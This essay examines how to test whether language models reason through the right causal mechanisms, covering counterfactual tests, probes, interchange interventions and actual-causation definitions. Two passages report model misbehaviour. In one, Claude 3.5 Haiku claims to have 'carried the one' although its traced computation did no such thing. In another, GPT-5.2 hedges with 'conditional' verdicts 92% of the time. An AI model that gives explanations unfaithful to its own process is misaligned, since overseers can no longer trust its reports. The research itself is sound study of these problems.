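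Always taking the most likely next word, as Han and colleagues did, makes a result repeatable. But it follows only one of the paths the model might have taken, and slightly different wording could have led to another. It is better to ask each version of the question many times and compare how often each answer appears. Mayne and colleagues did this for two models to find out how well a reader could do by always predicting the model's most common answer. The gain would have been 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% from the models' explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of what the explanations failed to predict, and it is a bigger problem for judging single answers than for averages.

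Even many runs may not show whether the plumber's remark changed a particular answer. If the remark raised the share of "still wet" answers from 30% to 80%, it clearly influenced the model. It must have made the difference in at least 50 of every 80 "still wet" answers, but the model might have given the other 30 without it. We therefore can't tell from these shares whether the explanation that came with a particular answer should have mentioned the plumber.

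## What can the model's internal workings add?

Besides comparing a model's answers, researchers with access to its internals can record what happens inside it during a single run, change part of it and see how the answer changes. A language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of layers before producing each word. A model that works out how fast water came into the basement must hold that rate somewhere in its activations, at least briefly.

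### Why finding a variable isn't enough

The usual tool for finding a variable is a probe, a small program trained to predict the variable from the model's activations. Even if a probe could predict the inflow from the activations in thousands of flood stories, the model might not use the inflow. Every story gives the water on the floor and the size of the pit, so if the activations preserve those two numbers, the probe may be adding them itself.

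Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme hypothetical case in *Parasite Features*, where a language model has one extra neuron (a single number in the activations). The neuron records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but it doesn't connect to any later part of the model. A probe would read the gender from it perfectly, although the neuron can't affect anything the model writes.

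*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used a probe to track how Qwen 2.5 7B represented the word "toaster" while the model read invented evidence that called a medical treatment "toaster". After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified the word as a treatment. Random sentences from medical trials did not have this effect, so the invented evidence must have caused the shift. But the probe alone can't show whether the shift affected the model's answers.

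*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this kind of link. A probe of a model's activations predicted fairly well how settled the model was on its next action, with a correlation of 0.77. But when the researchers pushed those activations in a chosen direction, or replaced parts of them with activations from another run, they could not reliably control the action. They warn that this doesn't prove the activations are irrelevant, because the experiments changed only certain layers and directions.

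### Swapping the inflow between two storms

An interchange intervention copies activations from one run of a model into another. Applying it to the basement example requires two stories in which the power is off throughout the storm. In story A, the familiar one, the pit holds 600 litres, the pump can remove 40 litres a minute, and 1,200 litres end up on the floor. In story B, the pit holds 900 litres, the pump can remove 50 litres a minute, and 2,700 litres end up on the floor. For each story, the model is asked how much water would have been on the floor if the pump had had a battery.

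```
Story A:            inflow = (1,200 + 600) / 60 = 30
                    with a battery: 0
Story B:            inflow = (2,700 + 900) / 60 = 60
                    with a battery: max(0, 60 × (60 − 50) − 900) = 0
A with B's inflow:  with a battery: 60 × (60 − 40) − 600 = 600
```

The tester runs the model on story B and saves the activations that seem to hold the inflow, then runs the model on story A, replaces the matching activations with the saved ones, and lets the model finish. If the model answers 600 litres, it must have combined B's inflow with A's pump and pit, because the floor stays dry in both original stories.

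| What the copied activations hold | Value in story B | Answer to story A after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The inflow | 60 | 600 |
| The inflow, calculated without the pit | 45 | 300 |
| The model's final answer | 0 | 0 |
| Something the model doesn't use | Any | 0 |

The swap identifies the model that leaves out the pit, whereas questions about pumps do not. An answer of 0 is less informative because the tester may just have copied the wrong activations.

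One successful swap could be luck, so researchers try many pairs of stories and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the model gives the answer the equations require. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should have a different effect from no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at the wrong target.

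If every such swap works, the equations are a causal abstraction of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines this using a fixed translation from the network's activations to the variables in the equations. Changing the activations, running the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the matching change in the equations and solving them.

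One example is a small network that takes four binary inputs and checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are the same only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so matching values are translated as "the first pair is equal". If all four inputs are 0, the network's answer is "yes". Replacing the two neurons' values with those from a run where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 changes the answer to "no", as it should.

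### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Large models rarely have such a tidy translation. The earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 comes from a 2025 Anthropic study in its Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers broke the activations into features, patterns that respond to recognisable properties of the text, and traced which features influenced which others.

In this sum, one path estimated the size of the result. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to another feature for sums near 92. A separate path handled the last digit. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths point to 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

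The researchers also changed a feature to see whether it had the expected effect. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume would have appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 plus 9 feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

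The model's explanation was that it had carried the one. But when the researchers traced the answer in the conversation where it gave this explanation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

The explanation is partly right about the model, which did use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But the model didn't carry, as the explanation claims. A judge who knows arithmetic would have no reason to object to that claim, and the model's mistakes might not show that it's false either, because an answer of 85 could come from a forgotten carry or from a size estimate that was too low.

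Anthropic's researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. That training doesn't require the model's explanation to match its method.

The same study contains a more encouraging example. Asked to choose one further symptom to ask about for a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, the model chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a problem with the bile ducts. So the model had inferred a hidden cause from its effects, and that inference influenced its question.

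Both are single cases in a model that is now old, and the diagrams leave out much of what the model did. In some of the study's other experiments, the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal strength to get an effect, which suggests those features were only part of the mechanism.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can also test what a network has learned without locating any variable inside it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, but good predictions don't require Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a force that depends on two bodies' masses and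 the distance between them.

The researchers therefore gave the model a new task that should be easy for anything that already works out forces. They trained it further on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of other systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force did not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

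This bears on mechanisms because a few examples never determine a whole rule, so a model has to fill in the rest, and how it does so shows which cases it treats as alike. The researchers trained models on the board game Othello that nearly always predicted legal moves. But when they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with the wrong pieces but the same legal moves. It had kept little information about the board beyond what its original task required.

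The comparison on force strengths is somewhat unfair to the model. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the model couldn't work it out from the positions, while the simple method received it directly. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces so that the masses dropped out, and the model still did badly.

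A model's failure to apply a law also doesn't prove that it doesn't know the law. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and 10 of the 450 force values, and most of the models' predictions for the rest were poor. The models could certainly have recited Newton's law, but they hadn't been told that the numbers were forces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the original failure to how positions were given to the model. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the model had to learn which symbols stood for nearby positions. The researchers trained new models on ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions each model received. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a probe could explain.

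| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short memory leads a model to Newton's method and a long one to Kepler's. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from probes, which don't show that either model used the quantity they detect. The model with the long memory also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing models by accuracy would favour the one that seems to lack the causal mechanism. To tell the two methods apart, a tester might knock the planet onto a new orbit halfway through. Newton's method needs only the latest positions and would adjust at once, while a model that fitted one ellipse to the whole path would make wrong predictions.

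### Counterfactuals in small transformers

There is less internal evidence on counterfactual reasoning. Miller and colleagues gave their small models a series of (x, y) pairs that followed y = βx + u, pointed to one pair, and asked what y would have been with a different x. A transformer learned to do this almost as well as possible.

To find out which parts of the network mattered, they trained versions with some parts missing. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and other layers that process each position separately. Versions with only attention layers learned the task, but a version without attention did no better than always guessing the average. Spreading the same number of attention units over more layers also helped. But recurrent networks, an older type without this kind of attention, also learned the task.

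These results show that the model has to bring together numbers from different places, which any method would require. They don't show that it works out the hidden term u, because the algebra allows a shortcut. Writing x′ and y′ for the counterfactual values:

```
y′ = βx′ + (y − βx) = y + β(x′ − x)
```

In the earlier example of Joe's exam, the shortcut gives 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 − 1) = 1.9 without calculating his remainder. Both methods always give the same answer, so no question could distinguish them. An interchange intervention might distinguish them, but Miller and colleagues relied on comparing networks. For most purposes the difference is harmless, because the shortcut still carries over what was particular to the original case.

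### Several accounts of one network

Looking inside a model should reduce underdetermination but doesn't remove it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different combinations of simpler steps can produce XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

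The researchers tested only two such algorithms and found 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons so that every swap had the required result. Both algorithms had such matches, so by this test the network computed XOR in two incompatible ways. The researchers also found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer.

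The translation between activations and variables can cause even more trouble. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for it if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. They also tested language models on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Even models with random weights, which had learned nothing and so couldn't do the task, matched an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy.

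Geiger and colleagues reply that only some translations should count, and that a good account should also help predict what the system does in new cases. Restricting the translations helps. When Sutter and Minder's team allowed only linear translations, which add up activations with fixed weights, the match was nearly perfect only after a model had finished training. Testing on new sentences of the same kind doesn't help enough, because the random models passed that test too.

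Even a linear translation can mislead, according to *Parasite Features*. Suppose a model's activations include a number c that records the colour of the pump, −1 for blue and 1 for red, but which the model never uses. Another number, s, determines the answer, with "dry" below zero and "wet" above. In both a blue-pump story and a red-pump story, s is −0.5. A translation that treats the sum c + s as one variable will copy that sum from the red story into the blue one. The sum rises by 2, and a swap along this diagonal spreads the rise evenly over both numbers:

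```
blue story before the swap:  c = −1,  s = −0.5   (dry)
blue story after the swap:   c =  0,  s =  0.5   (wet)
```

The answer changes as it would if the model treated red pumps as a cause of floods. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature, and they found examples in how language models handle grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Here the original stories reveal the mistake, because the model answers "dry" for red pumps too. But if the unused number had recorded the inflow, changing the story might not reveal the mistake, because the right answer does depend on the inflow.

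Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to prefer the simplest account, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one. Another is to require that an account justify leaving out parts of the network, and a third is to combine several kinds of evidence. Researchers could also accept many accounts, as long as they predict the model's behaviour and let people control it.

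The last reply is reasonable when the remaining accounts agree on what the tester wants to know. In the basement example, it doesn't matter which neurons hold the inflow if every account that passes includes the water in the pit. If one of them leaves that water out, the tester needs a swap for which that account and the others predict different answers, such as the swap between stories A and B.

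## When does a counterfactual test give the wrong verdict?

A counterfactual test can fail a model that has the right mechanism or pass one that has the wrong mechanism if the answer key is wrong or if both mechanisms would lead to the same answer. This applies whether the tester changes the story or swaps activations inside the model.

### When the floor gets wet either way

Suppose a fiercer storm brings 90 litres a minute into the basement while the power is off. In an hour, 5,400 litres come in, and 4,800 of them end up on the floor. With a battery, the pump would have removed 2,400 litres, leaving 2,400 on the floor. Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use, one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. By this test, the power cut didn't cause the floor to get wet, although it accounts for half the water on it.

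A yes-or-no question about the battery therefore can't show whether a model understands what the power cut did. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that the pump was running. To explain the 4,800 litres of water, it must also assume an inflow of 130 litres a minute. It will correctly answer that the floor would have been wet even with a battery. But if the tester asks how much water there would have been, it will answer 4,800 litres instead of 2,400.

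A counterfactual test most clearly gives the wrong verdict in cases of overdetermination, where two causes each suffice for the outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree, when either would have been enough. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent. On Halpern's definition, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is only part of it. But if the description also includes the fire's intensity, and two sources make a fiercer fire, each becomes a cause in its own right. Asking for an amount in litres instead of "wet or dry" adds the same kind of detail.

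Some outcomes either happen or don't, but the tester can often ask when they happen instead. At 90 litres a minute, the pit overflows either way, but it takes about 7 minutes without power and 12 minutes with it.

### When another cause was waiting

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the storm of 30 litres a minute, there is also a tenant who hates the noise of the pump and switches it off as soon as it starts. On the night of the storm the power is already out, so the pump is silent and the tenant stays in bed. If the power had stayed on, the tenant would have switched the pump off, and 1,200 litres would still have ended up on the floor. Philosophers call this preemption, because the power cut stopped the pump before the tenant could.

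Asking for a quantity doesn't help here because the answer is 1,200 litres with or without the power cut. The battery question fails too. A tester who forgets about the tenant will expect "dry" and mark down a model that took the tenant into account. Even if the tester remembers and expects "still wet", a model could give that answer because it took the tenant into account or because it based its answer on the storm overwhelming the pump.

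Halpern's definition, which picked out the stabbing as the cause of Jim's death, handles such cases too. It is a definition of actual causation, which is about what caused a particular outcome, as opposed to what causes outcomes of that kind in general. Halpern and Pearl published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

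1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. There are some other variables (possibly none) such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the fact, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. The fact contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no part of it would meet the first two conditions alone.

If the second condition holds without fixing any other variables, the fact passes the ordinary but-for test. To apply the definition to the tenant, let N be 1 if the tenant hates the noise and T be 1 if the tenant switches the pump off. As before, M is the mains and P is the pump's power.

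```
T = 1 if M = 1 and N = 1, otherwise 0
P = 1 if M = 1 and T = 0, otherwise 0

what happened:             M = 0,  T = 0,  P = 0    1,200 litres
mains on:                  M = 1,  T = 1,  P = 0    1,200 litres
mains on, T held at 0:     M = 1,  T = 0,  P = 1        0 litres
```

The last line makes the power cut an actual cause. The tenant's hatred of noise (N) is not an actual cause, because changing it leaves the mains off and the floor wet, whatever else we hold fixed.

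The 2015 version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. The 2001 version also allowed them to take values they never had, so it counted too many things as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 version, unlike the 2015 version, counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of death, because the loading would have mattered if B had fired and C had not.

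*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) describes another way to fix the test, which is to remove the preempted actions along with the cause and check whether the effect disappears. This is easy to turn into a test question, such as "If the tenant had been away that night, would a battery have kept the floor dry?" It would have if the power cut stopped the pump, but not if the storm overwhelmed the pump.

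Even with these repairs, the verdict can depend on how we choose the variables. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. Most people deny that the flip caused the arrival. Under Halpern's definition, it isn't a cause if a single variable records which track the train took. But if "went left" and "went right" are separate variables, we can hold "went left" fixed at its actual value, false. Without the flip, the train then takes neither track and doesn't arrive, so the flip counts as a cause.

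*Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) compares the equations for the train with those for a standard case of preemption. The only difference is that in the preemption case, the preempted cause needs one further condition, which holds in the example. In the basement example, that condition is the tenant's hatred of noise (N). If we take that hatred for granted and leave N out, the equations have the same form as the train's, although people would probably judge the two cases differently.

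Something besides the equations must therefore matter. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed adding assumptions about what normally happens, and a later version disregards any imagined situation that is less normal than the real one. A train that takes neither track is less normal than one that arrives, so the flip no longer counts as a cause. But it's also abnormal for a tenant who hates the noise to leave the pump running, and it's debatable whether that is less normal than a power cut. The equations do settle what would have happened under a stated change, so a tester can avoid the dispute by asking that instead of whether one thing "caused" another.

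### How models handle such cases

Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) tested several models on 25 cases of this kind in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*. Philosophers draw such cases as circles that stimulate or block one another, and the researchers described the drawings in words. In the simplest case of preemption, C leads to D, and D leads to E. A would lead to E by another route, but C blocks that route. Both A and C occur, and the model has to say whether E occurs and what caused it.

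GPT-4 correctly predicted the final outcome in all but two cases but identified the causes in only 13, including the simple preemption case. Given a slightly different prompt, a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 14 cases fully right and 9 partly right. GPT-4's results suggest that predicting an outcome is easier than identifying its causes, but the answer key is open to question. It is based on philosophers' intuitions, the researchers' own intuitions about cases no philosopher had discussed, and a definition of causation that the researchers adjusted until it fitted these diagrams.

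*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduced HCR-Bench, a larger test that treats ordinary people's judgements as the correct answers. It has 1,093 short stories with questions about whether one event caused another. With a plain prompt, nine models scored between 55% and 65%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 54%. Four people who tried 100 of the questions scored between 60% and 69%.

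Those scores are weak evidence of whether anyone understood the mechanisms. In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine, which is her job. Kate, who works in human resources but knows how to oil the machine, notices this and doesn't oil it either. The machine breaks down. Did Kate's failure to oil the machine cause the breakdown? The correct answer in the key is "yes", but a person could answer "no" because it wasn't Kate's job, while agreeing about what oil does for machines. The key also treats a 51–49 split among the original participants the same as a unanimous verdict. The benchmark measures agreement with the majority about what to call a cause, and Lewis would say that people can disagree about that while agreeing on the causal history.

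All of these models are old, but the 2026 survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* still concludes that models are good at short yes-or-no causal questions and weaker when the text is long and an event has several causes of different strengths.

### A premise that can come true in several ways

A tester who asks what would have happened with "half as much rain" may mean a storm half as heavy, but a model could reasonably imagine a storm that lasts half as long. The table shows how many litres would end up on the floor.

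| Reading of "half as much rain" | Power cut stopped the pump | Storm overwhelmed the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Half as heavy, for 60 minutes | 300 | 0 |
| Just as heavy, for 30 minutes | 300 | 300 |

A model that attributes the result to the storm and assumes a shorter one will answer 300 litres, so it will pass the test with the wrong mechanism. The question has to specify that the rain was lighter to distinguish between the two accounts.

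Some models avoid giving a definite verdict when the premises are vague. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested this with CausalT3, a set of 454 short cases. For counterfactual claims, the possible verdicts were "valid", "invalid" and "conditional". GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time. It rejected only 20% of the invalid counterfactual claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

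Chang describes this as paralysis. That seems fair for a clear case, but "it depends" is the best answer to the question about half as much rain, and experts may disagree about which cases are clear. To reduce the paralysis, Chang made the model answer again until a judge without an answer key found that the model's verdict followed from its reasoning. This made "conditional" verdicts rarer, but the model's verdicts overall weren't necessarily better, because the judge can also accept a verdict that follows from bad reasoning.

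After repeated failures, the procedure also required the model to state what further evidence would change its verdict, which would help with any ambiguous premise. An answer that notes that the result depends on whether the storm was lighter or shorter, and gives both results, gives the tester more information than one that assumes a reading without mentioning it.

The word "cause" can be ambiguous too. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, with no direct link from A to C. Yang and colleagues point out that "Does A cause C?" then has two defensible answers, depending on whether indirect causes count. They suggest asking about all the links together, so that the model's answer can show which ones it treats as direct.

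### Edits that change too much or too little

Even when the premise is clear, a test can give the wrong verdict if the changed story keeps a detail that depended on the original premise. In the basement story, an editor might change "the power failed" to "the power stayed on" but leave in a sentence about the owner finding the pump silent. A careful reader would conclude that the pump had broken and answer "still wet", which would be marked wrong because the answer key has "dry".

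*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using structural causal models to generate interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and job applicants' personal statements. For each personal statement, for example, the model's equations determined facts such as the applicant's gender, education and experience. GPT-4o then wrote the statement from those facts, a persona and a narrative template, with the persona and template serving as background factors. To change an applicant's gender, the researchers kept all the background factors, recalculated everything that depended on gender, and had GPT-4o write the statement again.

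In the equations, gender affects an applicant's rating only through factors such as education and work experience, so changing the applicant's gender may produce a statement that describes a different education. A person editing the original would probably change the name and pronouns and leave the degree alone.

The difference has a large effect on results. Toker and colleagues tested methods for estimating how much a change in one fact would alter a classifier's prediction, using the recalculated texts as the standard. One method, which had a language model edit the text, ranked the effects of two changes correctly only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best method, which looked for a similar existing text with the desired value, did so 74% of the time. On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people had written the changed versions, language-model edits had beaten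 this kind of search. The researchers conclude that the earlier benchmark mostly measured how well a model imitates human editing.

Hand editing is still the right way to test whether a hiring system reacts to a woman's name, because only the name should change. If the question is how the system would have treated her had she been a man, with everything that would have followed, the recalculated text is the right comparison. GPT-4o always writes the same text from the same facts, but changing one fact could also alter unrelated wording in the recalculated text. For a test about mechanisms, the safest course is to recalculate the case from its equations, write the new story from the results, and check that a reader can recover the same facts from it.

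Removing something from a scene can also make new things happen. CLEVRER is a benchmark of short videos in which objects collide on a flat surface. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that answers questions about the videos from a log of the objects' movements and collisions. For questions about what led to a collision, the program traces back through earlier events that involved the same objects, and it got 99.86% of them right. For questions about what would have happened without a certain object, it predicts that every event with that object in its history would disappear. It got only 59.85% of these questions fully right.

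Rovai attributes the difficulty to collisions that the removed object had prevented. If a red ball knocks a blue one off course just before the blue one would have hit a green one, removing the red ball causes a collision that isn't in the log. Rovai's program partly allows for this by predicting that any two objects that hit the removed one would otherwise have hit each other. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a ball that was only grazed might have hit the same target anyway. ALOE, a neural network that had learned how the objects tend to move, scored 75.6% on the counterfactual questions but did worse than the program on the explanatory ones.

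A tester should write the answer key by running the changed scene through the simulator, not by crossing events out of the original record. Stories about the real world have no simulator, and their equations may leave something out. For example, if the basement pump had a battery, it would send 1,800 litres of water outside, and some might seep back in. A model that mentions this shouldn't lose marks, but the tester could rule it out by stating in the question that the water goes into a street drain.

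### When the mechanism is in dispute

For real events, experts may know the outcome but not the mechanism. The fines for late pickup that He used as a test case come from a 2000 study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who offered more than one explanation for why the fines made parents late more often. Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy, and so felt less guilty about it. Or they may have learned from the small fine that the daycare centre wouldn't do anything worse.

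He's description of the case gives only the first explanation. A judge who used it as the reference would mark a model wrong for giving the second, although the original study presents both as serious possibilities. One could try to separate the explanations with a variation in which the city council, rather than the centre, sets the fine. The fine would still put a price on lateness, but it would reveal much less about how strict the centre is. The original study doesn't show whether lateness would still have increased under a council fine, so there is no established correct answer for grading the model on this variation.

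He graded only the direction of each effect, which avoids the problem, but a right answer then shows only that the model knew or guessed the direction. Sometimes even the direction is disputed, as He acknowledges for laws on carrying concealed handguns, one of the two topics on which models did worst. Some of the answers graded wrong may match the views of other researchers. An explanation of a real event should get credit if it fits the evidence, and a test that has to identify a single mechanism needs an invented case.

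### False failures

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, such as an arithmetic slip. To keep slips from deciding the verdict, the tester can choose easy numbers, allow a calculator, and make sure the rival mechanisms lead to very different answers. Listing those answers as options would also work, but it makes a lucky guess more likely.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps separate slips from stable errors. In He's study, taking each model's most common answer out of ten raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, so chance slips explain very few of the errors. But a model can make a stable error without being wrong about the causes. When He told models to answer as an experienced econometrician, accuracy on the questions about direction fell from 72% to 53%, and 65% of the wrong answers were "no significant change". The models may have been applying a stricter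 standard of evidence rather than a different account of the causes.

A counterfactual test can also fail because the model doesn't adopt the premise. Lin and colleagues note that a model must recognise the change and then reason correctly under it. A model told to suppose that pumps need no electricity may instead rely on what it knows about pumps, in which case we learn nothing from its answer about how it would have reasoned under the premise. Yang and colleagues doubt that telling the model at the start of the prompt to imagine a self-contained world solves this, since the model may ignore the instruction. A realistic premise can often replace the strange one. For example, a pump driven by pressure from the town's water supply would keep the floor dry during a power cut, which is consistent with what the model knows about pumps.

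Sometimes a counterfactual test gives the wrong verdict because its answer key is faulty. In e-CARE, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues criticise, one item asks for the effect of "He analyzed the composition of the soil." The options are that he discovered many different elements and that he did it. Having a few people answer the questions before testing any model would catch items like this.

A general bias towards "yes" or "no" can also distort the results. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid statements of association in Chang's test. According to *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a bias towards "yes" may arise because texts often state that one thing led to another but seldom mention that two events were unrelated. If "yes" is usually the right answer, a model that accepts claims readily will look better at causal reasoning than a cautious one. Chang therefore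 reports separately how often a model accepts valid claims and how often it rejects invalid ones.

### False passes

When a model passes undeservedly, the most common reason is probably that the test was in its training data. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised much or all of a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs from Tübingen. They also mention that newer versions of GPT got near-perfect results on questions from an early version of the paper on causal parrots. Nobody could tell whether the models had improved or had learned the published questions.

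Variations on a test case stop working once they are public. In the standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would otherwise have shattered it a moment later. Philosophers have discussed this case so often that a model could answer "Suzy" without reading the details. Changing the names or the object would make the case look new, but a model that has learned to pick the first person mentioned would still pass. A better variation changes the facts so that the familiar answer is wrong. For example, Suzy could throw first, but Billy could throw harder so that his rock arrives before hers.

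Using new numbers isn't enough either, because a model may have been trained on many problems with the same structure, as the small models were with if/else functions. The tester can keep some structures unpublished and add complications that the usual puzzles lack. Most puzzles about a power cut and a sump pump probably end with the battery keeping the floor dry. In the version with the tenant upstairs, the battery doesn't keep it dry, but a model that has only learned the usual ending will still answer "dry".

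## What results would justify saying that a model used the right mechanism?

A model can pass a counterfactual test without the right mechanism, so a tester has to work out how much evidence a pass provides before claiming anything about how the model reached its answers. Wang, whose paper on human decisions described narrators, also proposed a standard for when an account of a decision counts as an explanation. With some changes, that standard also works for causal questions.

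### Predicting, giving reasons and explaining

Wang separates three claims about a language model that researchers use to study people's choices. The model may predict what people choose, which its accuracy on new choices can show. It may give coherent, psychologically sensible reasons for those choices, which readers can judge. Or it may explain the choices, meaning that its account tracks whatever produced them. A narrator can do the first two, so to claim an explanation, a study has to do four things:

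1. Name what the account should track, such as a preference, a rule of thumb or what a person paid attention to.
2. Show that weaker rivals would not have produced the same results.
3. Use evidence suited to that target, such as an intervention that should change the decision if the account is right.
4. Limit the claim to the tasks and people in the study.

Wang's example is a model that predicts choices between gambles and attributes them to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A general dislike of risk might predict the same choices. Researchers could describe the same payouts as losses instead of gains, which should affect choices more if loss aversion is the cause. They would also have to check whether a narrator that saw each choice before explaining it, or one that repeated textbook psychology, would have mentioned loss aversion anyway. If the account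 passes these tests, it explains loss-sensitive choices in that setting, but not human decisions in general.

In the flood example, the target mechanism is the causal chain in which the power cut stops the pump, the pit overflows, and the floor floods. Rival explanations include a storm that overwhelmed the pump, a calculation that leaves out the pit, and reliance on the narrator. The interventions are variations of the example that distinguish the target from these rivals.

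The comparison with Wang is imperfect. One difference helps the tester, who wrote the basement's equations and so knows what causes the flood, whereas nobody can look up why a person chose a gamble. The other is that Wang aims to explain human decisions, while the claim that a model used the right mechanism is about the model's own computation. Correct answers and a correct explanation of the flood aren't enough to establish that claim.

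The narrator's position also differs, because Wang's narrator may already have access to the choice it has to explain, whereas a counterfactual question withholds the answer. The narrator must therefore get its answer from another source, perhaps a familiar belief about batteries, and the tester can measure how often this produces the right answer. Wang deliberately sets no numerical threshold, because suitable measures vary with the target, but a tester who has the narrator's success rate can be more exact.

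### How much a correct answer adds

Suppose a model that uses the mechanism gets each discriminating variation right 90% of the time, and a narrator gets it right 50% of the time. A correct answer is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to come from the mechanism user. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each independent correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.8. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Starting from even odds:

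```
four correct answers:                    1.8⁴ = 10.5         10.5 / 11.5 = 91%
four correct, all testing the same thing:  about 1.8          1.8 / 2.8  = 64%
three correct and one wrong:             1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17   1.17 / 2.17 = 54%
```

Four questions, one each about a battery, a generator, a solar panel and an extension lead from next door, all test whether the model knows that the pump had no power. If a model that gets one right will get them all right, the other three add no evidence.

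The result also depends on the starting odds. If a tester thought beforehand that only one such model in ten used the mechanism, four independent correct answers would raise the probability that this model used it to 54%, not 91%.

The narrator's success rate matters even more. If it gets 80% of the variations right, four correct answers multiply the odds that the model used the right mechanism by only 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to 62%. If the answer must be a number of litres and the narrator is right 5% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds by 18, more than the four yes-or-no answers together.

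It is therefore better to measure the narrator's rate than to assume it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) presents a framework for judging claims about AI systems' mental abilities. Researchers build systems that lack the claimed ability and check whether they produce the same outputs. If they do, the paper treats that as a reason to withhold the claim. For the flood story, a tester could remove every quantity and ask a model to answer anyway. Its score would show how often a model can answer correctly using only general beliefs about pumps and batteries.

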